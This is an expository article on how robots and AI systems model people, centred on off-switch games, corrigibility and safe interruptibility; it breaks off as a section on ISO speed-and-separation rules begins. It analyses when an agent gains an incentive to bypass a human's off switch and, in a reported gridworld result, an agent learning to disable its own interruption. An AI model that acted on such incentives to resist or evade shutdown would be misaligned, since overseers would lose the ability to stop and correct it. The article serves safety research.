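# Treating people as hazards or as agents with intentions in robotics and AI

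## Four ways to model a person, and the questions that separate them

A robot or software agent that works among people needs to predict what they will do, and engineers have used two broad approaches. A hazard model represents a person as a random process or a bounded disturbance, without explaining her behaviour by any goal. A goal-directed model predicts her actions from what she wants and believes. Much safety engineering relies on hazard models, because a guarantee that a machine will stop in time is stronger if it does not depend on guessing anyone's thoughts. Research on AI alignment, which tries to make AI systems do what people want, mostly relies on goal-directed models, and the machine also uses its predictions of what a person wants to help her get it. This person is called the machine's principal. The machine acts on her behalf, and her goals or instructions shape its objective.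 Anyone else the machine affects is a bystander.

### One nurse, four models

A delivery robot is carrying medicines down a hospital corridor when a nurse steps out of a doorway ahead, walks towards it and raises one hand. The robot's designers could have modelled her in at least four ways.

The robot could model the nurse as a point that keeps moving at its current velocity, with some noise. *Trends in Motion Prediction Toward Deployable and Generalizable Autonomy* (Wang, Lavoie and colleagues, 2025) describes this constant-velocity model as one of the simplest predictors, with acceptable performance over short horizons when little in the surroundings influences the motion. If the nurse walks at one metre per second, the model predicts she will be about a metre further on after one second, with uncertainty that grows over time. Her raised hand doesn't affect the prediction, because the model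 uses only her position and velocity.

A worst-case model uses no probabilities. The designers fix an action bound, the set of actions that the safety analysis assumes she might take, and the robot computes every place those actions could bring her. If she can move at up to 1.5 metres per second in any direction, then in two seconds she could be anywhere within three metres of where she stands. In a corridor 2.5 metres wide, that blocks the whole width. *A Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability-Based Framework for Predicting and Analyzing Human Motion* (2019) describes such predictions as overly conservative and says they slow robots down in practice. A tighter bound shrinks the blocked area, but *Robust, Informative Human-in-the-Loop Predictions via Empirical Reachable Sets* (2017) points out that the safety guarantee no longer holds if the bound leaves out things people really do.

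Under a goal-directed model, she is going somewhere for a reason, and her hand gesture is evidence of what she intends. She may be crossing to the supply room and greeting a colleague further down, or she may want the robot to stop.

Fourth, she may be a principal, which gives the robot a reason to do what she wants once it has worked out what that is.

All four models may well make the robot brake, so braking alone does not show which one the designers chose. But suppose the nurse steps back against the wall, clearing the way, and keeps her hand up. Only the robot that treats her as a principal takes her raised hand as a reason to wait. With the random-motion model, the robot drives on as soon as she is unlikely enough to be in its path. With the worst-case model, it drives on if it can find a speed and a path that avoid everywhere she could reach. A robot that predicts her goals without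 serving them may correctly infer that she wants it to stay put, and still drive past her.

### States, policies and hidden goals

Describing these differences exactly requires a few terms, most of them from the Markov decision process (MDP), the standard model of acting step by step when outcomes depend partly on chance. A state, s, describes the situation at one moment, which here means where the robot and the nurse are and how fast each is moving. The agent picks an action, a, and a table of transition probabilities gives the chance of each next state. A reward function, R, assigns each outcome a number for how good it is, and a discount factor between 0 and 1 can make later rewards count for less. A policy is a rule for what an agent does in each situation, possibly with probabilities. "Stop if anyone is within two metres" is a policy, though probably not the best one. Solving an MDP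 means finding the policy with the highest expected total reward.

Often the agent cannot observe everything that matters, and a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP) models that case. *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains* (Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra, 1998) brought techniques for POMDPs from operations research into AI. *Towards Intention Recognition for Robotic Assistants Through Online POMDP Planning* (2024) defines a POMDP as an MDP plus a set of possible observations and the probability of receiving each one. The agent keeps a belief, which assigns a probability to every state it might be in, and updates that belief as observations arrive. Its policy maps beliefs to actions.

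When a robot interacts with people, the part of the state it can't observe is often a person's intention. The survey *Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes in Robotics* (2022) identifies this as a key source of uncertainty specific to human-robot interaction. *Guided Exploration of Human Intentions for Human-Robot Interaction* (2018) uses the usual construction, which splits the state into a visible part x and a hidden part θ (theta), the person's intention. The model treats θ as constant during an encounter, and its transition probabilities incorporate a learned model of how people with each intention behave.

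A robot that plans this way can count gaining information as a benefit when it chooses an action. For example, it might slow slightly to see whether the nurse keeps coming. According to *Toward Seamless Physical Human-Humanoid Interaction* (2025), a robot carrying an object with a person can tilt it a little to prompt a clarifying response, and can make its grip more yielding while it is unsure. Exact solutions require too much computation for a humanoid robot, so engineers approximate them.

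In the construction just described, the nurse's intention, θ, affects the transition probabilities, as friction and battery drain do. It is a hidden fact that influences what happens next, but it is not part of the robot's objective.

### Noisy rationality

To learn about a hidden goal from behaviour, the robot needs a rule connecting the two. People do not pursue their goals perfectly, so the usual rule assumes that they are noisily rational: they choose better options more often than worse ones, and make fewer mistakes when more is at stake. Written out, the probability that a person with goal θ takes action a_H in state s is

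P(a_H | s, θ) = exp(β · Q(s, a_H; θ)) / Σ exp(β · Q(s, a′; θ))

where the sum runs over every action a′ open to her. Q is the total reward she can expect, by the lights of her own goal, if she takes that action now. β (beta) sets how reliably she picks the better option.

Suppose the nurse wants to stop the robot and can either raise her hand or walk on, with raising it worth 2 units more to her. With β = 1, she raises it with probability e²/(e² + 1), or about 88 per cent. The probability rises to 98 per cent if the gap is 4 units and falls to 62 per cent if it is half a unit. With β = 0, it is 50 per cent whatever the size of the gap, and as β grows, it approaches 100 per cent. Doubling every reward and halving β leaves the probabilities unchanged, so a value of β means little unless the scale of the rewards is also given.

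The robot can also use the same rule in reverse, to infer what people want from what they do. Suppose 10 per cent of the staff who step into the corridor want to stop the robot, while the other 90 per cent are heading for the supply room and prefer walking on by the same 2 units. If the robot sees a person raise a hand, the probability that this person wants it to stop rises, by Bayes' rule, from 10 per cent to 0.088 / (0.088 + 0.107), or about 45 per cent. With β = 0.1 it would have risen only to 12 per cent, because a robot that expects people to act almost at random learns almost nothing from watching them.

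This formula, also known as Boltzmann rationality, is widely used. *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (2022) traces it to 1960s work on recovering an objective from optimal behaviour, and then to inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward function from what someone does. It is also the standard assumption in reinforcement learning from human feedback, where developers train a language model on people's choices between pairs of answers (*Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, 2026).

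Its meaning is less settled than its popularity suggests. Fisac, Bajcsy and colleagues (2018), in *Probabilistically Safe Robot Planning with Confidence-Based Human Predictions*, flew a small quadcopter around a walking person and read β as the robot's confidence in its own model. Someone who swerves around a coffee spill looks irrational to a robot that does not know about the spill, but she is behaving perfectly sensibly. Their quadcopter therefore kept a running estimate of β. When the person stopped moving as predicted, the estimate fell, the predictions spread out, and the robot gave her more room. (The notation is a trap here. In Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, β divides the utility, so that β = 0 means a perfectly rational person and a large β a random one. Wherever β appears below without comment, larger means more rational.)

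For any β above zero, the formula gives the highest probability to the action that is best for the person's goal, so it cannot describe someone who reliably leans towards a worse one. *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* nonetheless finds that a β fitted to the person can approximate many known systematic biases well enough to improve the inferred reward. This is plausible if the gain comes from giving biased choices less weight rather than from understanding them. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) accepts that the formula is useful but argues for richer models that include the reasons and evaluative concepts that guide people's decisions.

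### Three questions inside one contrast

Choosing whether to model a person as a hazard or an agent involves at least three decisions, which a designer can make separately. Let s be the situation when the robot makes its plan, a_H what the person does next, and a_R what the robot plans to do.

One question is whether a person's action depends on a goal, θ. If designers think it doesn't, they need only P(a_H | s), the probability of each action in the present situation. If they think it does, they use P(a_H | s, θ). A model without θ can still predict well. *Human Motion Trajectory Prediction* (Rudenko, Palmieri and colleagues, 2019) sorts prediction methods into physics-based ones, which project motion forward by Newtonian rules, pattern-based ones, which learn typical movements from recorded data, and planning-based ones, which reason about where a person is trying to go. Wang and colleagues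 report that deep-learning methods, which learn patterns from large datasets, now dominate the benchmarks. A network trained on data from enough corridors could predict that people in scrubs turn in at the supply room, without an explicit variable for wanting supplies.

θ lets a model predict what a person will do when circumstances change. *Discovering Agents* (2022) defines agents as systems that would adapt their policy if their actions influenced the world differently. If the hospital reprogrammed its robots to ignore hands and obey a red button on the wall, the nurse would soon start pressing the button. A model that includes her goal predicts the switch immediately, whereas a model fitted only to past movements would need new data.

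One question is whether the person's action depends on what the robot does. If it does, the formula becomes P(a_H | s, a_R, θ). Fisac and colleagues explicitly assume that it does not. Their walker has a destination but never reacts to the quadcopter, so the quadcopter alone must avoid a collision. They chose this partly as a precaution, since a person who does step aside only makes things safer. Dragan (2017), in *Robot Planning with Mathematical Models of Human State and Action*, objects that people are more than moving obstacles because they respond to the robot. For example, a driver brakes when a car starts to merge in front of her. In Dragan's model, the probability of a person's whole course of action depends on θ and on the robot's whole course of action.

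Something can also react to the robot without having a goal, as an automatic door does. Rudenko and colleagues likewise classify a method's awareness of other agents separately from how it models motion, so a purely physical model can include people who veer away from one another.

Another question is whether the person's goal enters the robot's own objective. If it does, the reward changes from a fixed R(s, a_R) to R_θ(s, a_R), which depends on what the person wants. Two of the examples that Dragan describes have nearly the same structure but differ on this point. In one, a robot handing someone an object predicts that she will grab it in whatever way is most comfortable at that instant, even if she must then twist her arm to put it down. The robot holds the object so that the easy grasp is also a good one for the rest of the task, and the reward it maximises is her comfort. In the other,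 an autonomous car predicts how a human driver will respond to its manoeuvres and picks the one whose predicted response is best for the car. The car uses the driver's goals only to predict her response.

*A Unified Framework for Robots that Influence Humans over Long-Term Interaction* (2025) describes a family of systems that, like the car, choose actions to draw particular reactions from people. The moral objection to managing people this way comes later. Dragan recommends that robots meant to help someone optimise for what that person wants and treat the person's actions as evidence of it.

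The nurse's four models answer the questions like this:

| Model of the nurse | Does her action depend on her goal? | Does it depend on the robot's plan? | Does her goal enter the robot's reward? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random motion | No | Usually not | No |
| Worst-case disturbance | No | No, but the bound should cover any reaction | No |
| Goal-directed agent | Yes | In some versions | No |
| Principal | Usually | Usually | Yes |

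A robot can still protect a person when the answer in the last column is "no". *Fast Confidence-Aware Human Prediction via Hardware-accelerated Bayesian Inference for Safe Robot Navigation* (Lu, Bui and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that uses the noisily rational formula to infer where each person is heading and how closely she keeps to the model. In the paper's grocery-store example, the goals are the positions of items on the shelves and β is 0.1, 0.5 or 1.5. The system updates its predictions 125 times a second and sends them to a route planner as a map of probably occupied space. One version of the planner adds a penalty of 1,000 to any step where the chance of a collision reaches 10 per cent. This penalty is a fixed part of R, and it is the same whether the shopper wants milk or wants the robot out of her way, because the system uses her goal only to predict where she will be.

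The last column also determines what it means for the robot to defer to her. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues show that if a robot treats the person at its off switch as part of the environment, whose choice is random, it gains nothing by waiting for that choice. The next section works through the proof.

### Thieves, sleepers and seizures

Some people fit neither "hazard" nor "agent", and the separate questions handle them better.

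Suppose a thief tries to open a robot's medicine drawer. The robot will protect the drawer better if it models what he wants and that he is watching it than if it treats him as a moving object. It should not help him. A chess opponent also has a goal that the machine should model but not serve, and her case shows that the last question was worded imprecisely. One side's gain in chess is the other's loss, so the machine's reward is the negative of hers, and her goal does enter the machine's objective, with a minus sign. To serve someone, then, a robot must do better by its own reward function when she gets what she wants.

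A sleeping patient presents the reverse problem, because he has interests but does nothing that could reveal them. Quiet is one of those interests, so at two in the morning the robot should take the corridor slowly and mute its chime. But he lies still whether he is a light sleeper or a heavy one, so the two hypotheses give his behaviour the same probability and Bayes' rule leaves the robot's belief unchanged. The robot has to learn his wishes from the ward's rules, something he asked for yesterday, or general knowledge about sick people and noise.

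A patient having a seizure may swing an arm up in front of the robot without intending to. If the robot applied the update from the earlier example, it would raise the probability that he wants it to stop from 10 to 45 per cent, even though the movement is no evidence of what he wants. Setting β to zero removes this false inference, but the model then predicts that he is equally likely to do anything, whereas a convulsing body moves in fairly characteristic ways. It is better to combine a hazard model of his movements, P(a_H | s), with a reward R_θ that still depends on what he needs, so that the robot keeps clear of the arm and also calls for help.

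It is possible to model a person as a hazard and still care about them. The same person can also need different models within a minute, as the nurse would if she slipped on a wet floor with her hand still raised.

### Dennett's stances

*Intentional Systems* (Dennett, 1971) gives the best-known version of the predictive half of this contrast. In it, the philosopher Daniel Dennett considers someone trying to guess a chess computer's next move. From the physical stance, the player would predict the move from the machine's physical state and the laws of nature. This is possible in principle but hopelessly impractical, and people mostly reserve it for breakdowns, such as when a computer doesn't respond because it is unplugged. From the design stance, the player relies on what each part is for and assumes that it works, as a typist expects the typewriter's bell to ring near the margin. From the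 intentional stance, the player assumes that the machine will do whatever is most rational given its goals and information. Dennett thought only this last approach was manageable against a good chess program.

The stances apply reasonably well to the corridor. The physical stance suits the nurse when she is falling and the patient when he or she is having a seizure. Someone who expects the nurse at eight because the drug round starts then is using something close to the design stance. Interpreting the raised hand requires the intentional stance, and the noisily rational formula is a version of that stance that relaxes the assumption of perfect rationality.

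Dennett says explicitly that the choice between stances is pragmatic. A person can switch at will between playing against a computer as an opponent and opening it up to repair it, without being inconsistent. *Formalising the intentional stance 2* (2025) gives a mathematical version of the idea in which the stance is still optional and there are generally many ways to interpret one system as an agent. The paper also casts doubt on whether agents and non-agents can be told apart in principle, which conflicts with tests like the one in *Discovering Agents*. A robot designer doesn't have to settle this dispute to use an interpretation that predicts behavior well.

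The stances cannot determine whose goals count. Dennett says that we adopt the intentional stance towards a chess computer whether or not it is a moral agent. In *Conditions of Personhood*, he applies it to a potted ivy, which "wants" to get out of the shade and will grow around a corner to do it. He argues that being predictable in this way is necessary for being a person, but far from sufficient. Even personhood would not settle whose goals should count for a robot, since the thief is a person too. Dennett quotes the philosopher Thomas Nagel's remark that extremely hostile behaviour towards someone is compatible with treating him as a person.

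A visitor who raises a hand in the same corridor may show the robot what she wants as clearly as the nurse did. But whether the robot should wait for her depends on what authority the hospital gives visitors, which the robot cannot learn by watching her.

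## The off switch: a random event or a human decision

Suppose the nurse carries a remote control that switches the delivery robot off. Whether the robot has any reason to leave the remote working depends on how it models her. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues built a small model, the off-switch game, to work out why. They compare it to the prisoner's dilemma because it leaves out almost everything about real people and machines to isolate one incentive.

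### Three moves and a payoff table

Suppose the robot has found an unattended tray of medicines and is deciding whether to return it to the pharmacy. Returning it is worth +10 to the nurse if someone forgot the tray, and −10 if she left it there for a patient who needs it in ten minutes. The nurse knows which is true, but the robot doesn't, and it assigns a probability of 0.7 to the tray having been forgotten.

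U is the value of the action to the nurse. The robot moves first. It can act at once, which bypasses the switch. It can announce its plan and wait for the nurse to press the switch or let it carry on. Or it can switch itself off, which is worth 0.

| Robot's move | Nurse presses the switch | Nurse lets it carry on |
|---|---|---|
| Wait | 0 | U |
| Act at once | U | U |
| Switch itself off | 0 | 0 |

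The robot's reward is the nurse's utility. The robot has no competing aim or survival instinct, so any reason to bypass her must come from its beliefs about her and about U.

Let π(U) be the probability that she lets the robot carry on when the action is worth U. The robot's incentive to wait, Δ (delta), is the expected value of waiting minus the expected value of the better alternative:

Δ = E[π(U) · U] − max{E[U], 0}

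where E is the average over the robot's belief. Subtracting the two alternatives separately gives an equivalent form:

Δ = min{ E[−U · (1 − π(U))], E[U · π(U)] }

Waiting has to be better than both acting and switching off. The first term compares it with acting by measuring the loss that the nurse's vetoes prevent, and the second compares it with switching off by measuring the benefit of the actions she permits.

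In the tray example, acting yields 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 10 = 4 on average. A rational nurse permits the action exactly when it is good for her, so waiting yields 10 in seven cases out of ten and 0 in the rest, an average of 7. Δ is therefore 7 − 4 = 3.

This result does not depend on the numbers. A rational person's veto only removes losses, so Δ is never negative, and it is positive whenever the robot thinks U could be either positive or negative. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that the reasoning is the same as in the standard decision theory result that free information never has negative expected value. A robot that is 99 per cent sure about the tray still gains by waiting, though only 0.1.

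### A coin that presses as often as she does

The nurse now behaves as before, but the robot models her differently. Its designers treat the switch as part of the environment. In their records, staff let the robot carry on 70 per cent of the time, so the model gives the nurse a 0.7 probability of doing so, whatever the tray is for. In game theory terms, a chance node has replaced her decision. Waiting is then worth 0.7 × 4 + 0.3 × 0 = 2.8, less than the 4 from acting, so Δ is −1.2.

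Changing the numbers would not make waiting the better choice. If the probability of permission is p and does not depend on U, waiting is worth p · E[U] + (1 − p) · 0. This is a weighted average of the values of acting and switching off, so it cannot exceed the larger of them. Waiting can at best tie with the better option, which requires p to be 0 or 1, or E[U] to be 0.

Judged as a forecast, there is nothing wrong with this model. A rational nurse also permits 70 per cent of the time, because 70 per cent of the trays are forgotten ones. Counting how often people press the switch would never reveal the mistake. What the model leaves out is that her presses line up with the value of the action, and rearranging Δ makes this visible:

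Δ = Cov(π(U), U) − |E[U]| · P(C)

Here C is the event that the person overrules what the robot would have done by itself, and Cov is the covariance, which is positive when she permits good actions more often than bad ones. The second term is 4 × 0.3 = 1.2 for both the nurse and the coin. The covariance is 4.2 for the nurse and zero for the coin. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues derive the version of this formula for a normally distributed belief. They describe the second term as the loss the robot would expect if something unconnected to U, such as lightning, operated the switch.

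A robot that models the person at the off switch as a random hazard has no reason to wait for her decision, even if it accurately predicts how likely she is to press the switch. Modeling her as someone with goals is not enough, because the argument for waiting also requires the robot's reward to be the same as hers.

### People who press at the wrong time

Nurses make mistakes, and the game can include them through the noisily rational formula. For the rest of this section β divides the utility, so larger means more random:

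π(U) = 1 / (1 + exp(−U/β))

If q is the probability that the nurse decides correctly about the tray, waiting is worth 7q − 3(1 − q), or 10q − 3. This exceeds 4 only if q is above 0.7, which requires β to be below about 11.8. Because the possible gain and loss are the same size, the robot should wait only for someone who is right more often than its own best guess, which is right 70 per cent of the time.

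| Robot's model of the nurse | Permits if the tray is forgotten | Permits if a patient needs it | Value of waiting | Δ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rational | 100% | 0% | 7 | +3 |
| Noisily rational, β = 5 | 88% | 12% | 5.8 | +1.8 |
| Noisily rational, β = 20 | 62% | 38% | 3.2 | −0.8 |
| Random | 70% | 70% | 2.8 | −1.2 |

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of an autonomous car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool. They think it would be irresponsible for the car to show the child a big red off switch. The car has little doubt about what it should do, and the child's presses carry almost no information about whether the car is doing the right thing. If the car were 95 per cent sure that driving on was right, with the same stakes as the tray, it should wait only for a passenger who is right more than 95 per cent of the time (β below about 3.4). The toddler may well press the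 switch for a reason, perhaps because she feels sick, but the only unknown in the game is the value of the planned action, which her presses barely track. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues add that the argument rests on her limited reasoning and would not apply to an adult with a physical disability.

The noisily rational formula makes the nurse equally likely to err in either direction about the tray, but real people often err more in one direction. Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues (2017), in *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game*, solve the game for any belief and any pattern of human error. The solution needs only five numbers: the chance that the action is good, the average gain if it is, the average loss if it is not, and how reliably the person decides in each case. Acting is better than waiting when the expected gains lost through her wrong vetoes exceed the expected losses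 prevented by her right ones.

One uncomfortable consequence is that the robot may bypass a cautious person but wait for a careless one. A cautious nurse stops every bad action but also vetoes half of the good ones. Her wrong vetoes lose 0.7 × 0.5 × 10 = 3.5 and her right ones prevent a loss of 0.3 × 10 = 3, so the robot does better by bypassing her. A careless colleague never vetoes a good action and catches one bad action in ten, which prevents a loss of 0.3 and loses nothing, so the robot waits. The result reverses when the stakes are higher. If taking the wrong tray has a value of −100, acting is worth −23, and the robot's best alternative to waiting is to switch itself off. Waiting for the cautious nurse is then worth 3.5 and waiting for the careless colleague is worth −20, so the robot waits only for the nurse.

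### Certainty, and uncertainty about the wrong thing

The incentive to wait disappears if the robot is certain of U. When U is positive, Δ reduces to −U · (1 − π(U)), and when U is negative, it reduces to U · π(U). Neither expression can be above zero. A robot that is sure that returning the tray is worth 10 expects to lose about 1.2 by waiting for a nurse with β = 5, because she would wrongly stop it 12 per cent of the time. Δ is zero only if the person is perfectly rational, and even then the robot has no positive reason to wait.

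A designer might respond by making the robot less certain than its evidence warrants. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested this in a version of the game where the robot gets a noisy reading of what a customer wants. The incentive to wait grew with the robot's uncertainty, but the value the robot produced peaked when that uncertainty matched the evidence and fell beyond that point, more steeply when the robot had more actions to choose from. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also acknowledge that the human's press is the only source of information about U in their game. A robot that could learn about U elsewhere would have less reason to wait.

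The incentive can fail because the robot is certain or because its model is wrong. A wrong model is harder to deal with, because the robot can remain properly uncertain and still ignore people. Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, shows this with a sign error. (CIRL, cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, is the assistance game from which the off-switch game comes.) A robot chooses between a safe action worth 1 and a risky one worth 2 − 52θ, which is either 2 or −50 because θ is 0 or 1 with equal probability. Only the human knows θ. In one robot out of ten, a programmer has typed a plus instead of the minus, so that robot calculates that the risky action is worth 2 or 54, both more than 1. It has the correct prior over θ and treats instructions as evidence about θ, but nothing it could learn about θ would change its choice. In 5 per cent of all cases it causes a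 loss of 50, which lowers the average by 2.5, more than the most the human could otherwise gain.

Giving the human a shutdown command doesn't help, since the faulty robot treats the command as more evidence about θ. Carey then hard-codes the robot to obey the command, so the human can order the safe action and shut the robot down if it does something else, for an average of 0.9. Carey argues that a shutdown button is meant to work after the other assurances have failed, so it should not depend on a correct prior and a correct reward function.

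Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017), in *Should Robots be Obedient?*, reach a more mixed conclusion. In their model, a person orders an action in every round, and the robot estimates her θ from the orders so far, then either obeys or does something else. If the person is noisily rational and the robot models her correctly, it does better than a robot that obeys every order, because it can recognize her mistakes. Over time it obeys only the orders that are best for her. This argument for allowing disobedience depends on the robot's model of the person being correct.

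Their analysis of incorrect models finds that misjudging β can be harmless, but leaving out something she cares about is worse. If the robot picks the θ that makes her orders most probable, a wrong β rescales its estimate and leaves the ranking of actions unchanged. This is not guaranteed if the robot combines her orders with a prior belief. In simulations with ten actions and ten features (the measurable properties that determine an action's value), robots with missing features obeyed less than they should have and could do worse than a robot that always obeyed. For instance, a robot with no concept of a patient's timetable would treat "leave that tray" as a mistake. Robots with extra, irrelevant features were more obedient and still did better than a robot that always obeyed.

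Milli and colleagues therefore recommend erring towards richer models and towards obedience. They also propose a test in which the robot always obeys its first ten orders and checks how often its own model, given each order alone, would have chosen the same action. Frequent disagreement suggests that the model is missing something, so the robot keeps obeying. In the simulations, this helped robots with missing features and did not hurt the others. Carey objects that the test catches only errors that cause disagreement. If the robot's model cannot distinguish a good action from a bad one, the robot will record perfect agreement with the human's orders and then carry out the bad action.

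Later work has kept both conditions. In *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025), the human sends a signal from which a learning system estimates her utilities. If she is only boundedly rational, the robot will leave the switch alone only if it is uncertain about those utilities, so a learning system that outputs point estimates without error bars is a poor choice. *The Veto Variable* (2026) likewise concludes that deference weakens if the agent is overconfident or the human irrational. It also takes seriously an alternative it credits to Paul Christiano, in which developers reward deference directly in training and penalise avoiding shutdown. The agent then does not need to calculate Δ, but the trained habit must carry over to situations unlike those in training.

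### When each side knows something the other does not

The original game assumes that the nurse knows everything relevant that the robot knows. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) drops that assumption and finds that the robot can lose its incentive to wait, even with a perfectly rational human, a correct model and a shared goal.

In their example, a user wants an assistant to delete some files. Her operating system is version 1.0 or 2.0, and only she knows which. The assistant has code that works on only one version, and only the assistant knows which. All four combinations are equally likely.

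| | Code for version 1.0 | Code for version 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| User has version 1.0 | +3 | −5 (computer crashes) |
| User has version 2.0 | −1 (nothing happens) | +5 |

If the assistant always waits, the user's best policy is to permit on version 2.0 and refuse on 1.0, which averages (−1 + 5)/4 = 1. The pair does better if the assistant runs the old code without asking and asks only about the new code. This averages (3 − 1 + 5)/4 = 7/4 and is the unique best joint policy. It works partly because a user who knows the policy can infer from the question that the code is new.

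Garber and colleagues prove that the assistant can always wait without loss if the human observes everything it observes, and that it never needs to wait if it observes everything the human observes. They prove no such simple rule for cases between these extremes, where telling the human more can make the best policy wait less. In a variant with three versions, letting the user see her full version number rather than just the first digit raises the average payoff from 1 to 4/3, but the assistant then asks about only one type of code instead of both. Letting the assistant send a few more messages can also make the best policy wait less. An assistant that can report everything it has seen can always wait without loss, but reports from a fast system with many sensors are unlikely to be complete.

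These findings fit the conditions in *Human Control* (2023), which proves that an assistance-game agent will shut down on request if, among other things, the human never asks for shutdown unnecessarily and the agent knows what the human has observed. The second condition is hard to meet for a robot in a corridor if it can't see what the nurse sees around the corner.

Several extensions from 2025 seek incentives that depend less on the human's judgement. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) starts from the game of Garber and colleagues and replaces uncertainty about preferences with a ranked set of utilities, where a lower one counts only after the higher ones. One term equals 1 exactly when waiting and receiving an "off" would shut the system down. This approach is closer to a rule than to an inference, and deference depends on the designers having ranked the utilities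 correctly. *The Oversight Game* (2025) also avoids inferring preferences and addresses when to use scarce human oversight. *On Corrigibility and Alignment in Multi Agent Games* (2025) extends the original approach to several agents and obtains deference in particular cases by giving them suitable beliefs about the game and about how rational the human is.

### Learning as if nobody had pressed

A machine can also be designed to accept interruption while treating the human entirely as a disturbance. Orseau and Armstrong's 2016 paper *Safely Interruptible Agents* assumes instead that the operator has specified the reward correctly, so pressing the button gives no information about what the machine's goal should be.

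Their robot earns 0.6 for sorting boxes inside a warehouse and 1 for carrying boxes in from outside. Half the time it rains, and the operator has to shut the robot down and carry it in, so that trip earns nothing. A robot that counts these shutdowns as part of the task learns to stay inside and sort. By protecting it from the rain, the operator has unintentionally taught it to avoid the more important job.

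Orseau and Armstrong treat an interruption as a temporary change of policy, during which the agent follows a different policy from its own. They call an agent safely interruptible if, despite interruptions, its behaviour approaches what would be best if it were never interrupted again.

Whether a learning algorithm qualifies can come down to one term in its update rule. Q-learning and Sarsa, two standard reinforcement learning algorithms, both keep a table of estimates Q(s, a), one for each action in each state. After each step they move the estimate towards a target, which is the reward just received plus a discounted estimate for the next state s′:

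Q-learning target: r + γ · max Q(s′, a′)

Sarsa target: r + γ · Q(s′, action actually taken next)

γ (gamma) is the discount factor, and the maximum is over all actions a′ available in s′. Suppose the operator forces a useless action in s′. Sarsa uses the low value of that action in its target, so its estimate for the step that led to s′ falls. Sarsa is "on-policy", which means it learns the value of what it actually does, including the interruptions. Q-learning uses the value of the best action available in s′, whether or not the agent takes it, so the interruption doesn't change its estimate. It is "off-policy", which means it can learn about the best policy while following another.

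The proof that Sarsa fails uses an example with γ = 0.5. The agent can earn 0.9 at every step where nobody interrupts it, or 1 at every step by passing through a place where somebody may. Without interruptions, the first option is worth 1.8 and the second 2. If interruptions happen at least half the time, the second is worth no more than 1.75, so Sarsa learns to choose the first. Q-learning still values the second at 2. A small change makes Sarsa safe too. When an interruption occurs, the update uses an action drawn from the agent's own policy instead of the forced one.

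The guarantees hold only as learning time goes to infinity. They require the agent to keep trying every action in every state, so pressing the off switch must sometimes fail at first, which is awkward for an emergency stop. The probability that it works rises towards 1 as learning continues. *Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2017) addresses the same problem for several agents learning at once.

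In *AI Safety Gridworlds*, Leike, Martic and colleagues (2017) tested the idea in a simulated warehouse on a small grid. The agent receives 50 points for reaching a goal and loses 1 per step. Its path crosses a cell that has a 50% chance of halting it for the rest of the episode, but it can take a detour over a button that disables the halting. They trained two algorithms for a million steps each. A2C, an on-policy algorithm, learned to use the button. Rainbow, an off-policy relative of Q-learning, ignored the interruptions, as the theory predicts. The two algorithms differ in many other ways, so this is weaker evidence than a comparison that changed only the update rule. The result also depended on a small change to Rainbow's implementation, which made it learn from the action the interruption imposed instead of the one it had proposed.

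Another grid in the same study shows a drawback of off-policy learning. The agent can drink a flask of whisky for 5 points on its way to gold worth 50 points, but it then moves at random 90 per cent of the time. Rainbow drinks the whisky because it evaluates the state after drinking as though it could still walk straight to the gold. A version of Rainbow with Sarsa's update learns to avoid the whisky. An algorithm that ignores an operator's interference with its actions will also ignore other interference, including some it ought to avoid.

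The interruptible robot learns nothing from the nurse. If she stops it from removing a patient's tray, a Q-learning robot will still try to remove the next one, because the interruption doesn't change its estimate of that action's value. The robot in the off-switch game would treat her pressing the switch as evidence and, with β = 5, lower its probability that the tray was forgotten from 70 per cent to about 24 per cent. Orseau and Armstrong's robot accepts any number of interruptions without having to model people's judgement, which makes it safer, but its designers have to put whatever the nurse meant into the reward themselves.

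### A switch outside the agent's reasoning

Carey prefers a small shutdown module to either approach. The module should be simple enough for engineers to verify and should work even if the rest of the system contains serious errors. Guidance for developers of AI agents in 2026 similarly recommends building shutdown and override mechanisms as system-level privileges that operate outside the agent's reasoning loop. Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority, in a case study of the open-source agent OpenClaw, recommends that kill switches run on a control plane separate from the agent. Such a switch stops the agent whether it would have classed the press as noise or as evidence.

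However, an external switch does not change the agent's incentives. In Carey's examples, a robot with the wrong reward still expects to do better wherever the override does not apply. Compensating the robot for shutdown is hard to get right. A large reward for shutdown makes even a correctly programmed robot shut itself down, and a reward that exactly matches what it expected from continuing leaves it indifferent, so any slight advantage could decide what it does. Carey therefore asks for a system that also has no incentive to remove the module and a small incentive to keep it. He thinks a value-learning system could do this, but he does not construct one.

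Stopping the robot may not undo the harm, either. In the game, switching off has a value of 0, but a robot that halts halfway to the pharmacy still has the patient's medicines. The 2026 guidance therefore makes whoever controls the agent's environment responsible for halting the agent and, where necessary, reversing its effects.

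## Planning for the worst a person might do

An off switch only helps if someone presses it in time, so factory robots also slow down and stop by themselves when a person comes close. The rule for setting this distance assumes that the person could walk straight at the robot at any moment, whatever they are trying to do. This is about as close as engineers come to treating a person purely as a hazard.

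### How close is too close

Engineers call the rule speed and separation monitoring. A sensor measures the gap between the person and the robot, and the robot has to be able to stop before that gap closes. The formula for the gap used to stand in a technical specification, ISO/TS 15066, which supplemented the main standard for industrial robots, ISO 10218. Hartmann, Hamříková and colleagues (2026), in *Evolution of Safety Requirements in Industrial Robotics*, report that the 2025 edition of ISO 10218 absorbed the specification and made the formula binding. (The first part of the standard excludes health-care robots and mobile platforms, so it would not cover the hospital's delivery robot, but the arithmetic is the same.)

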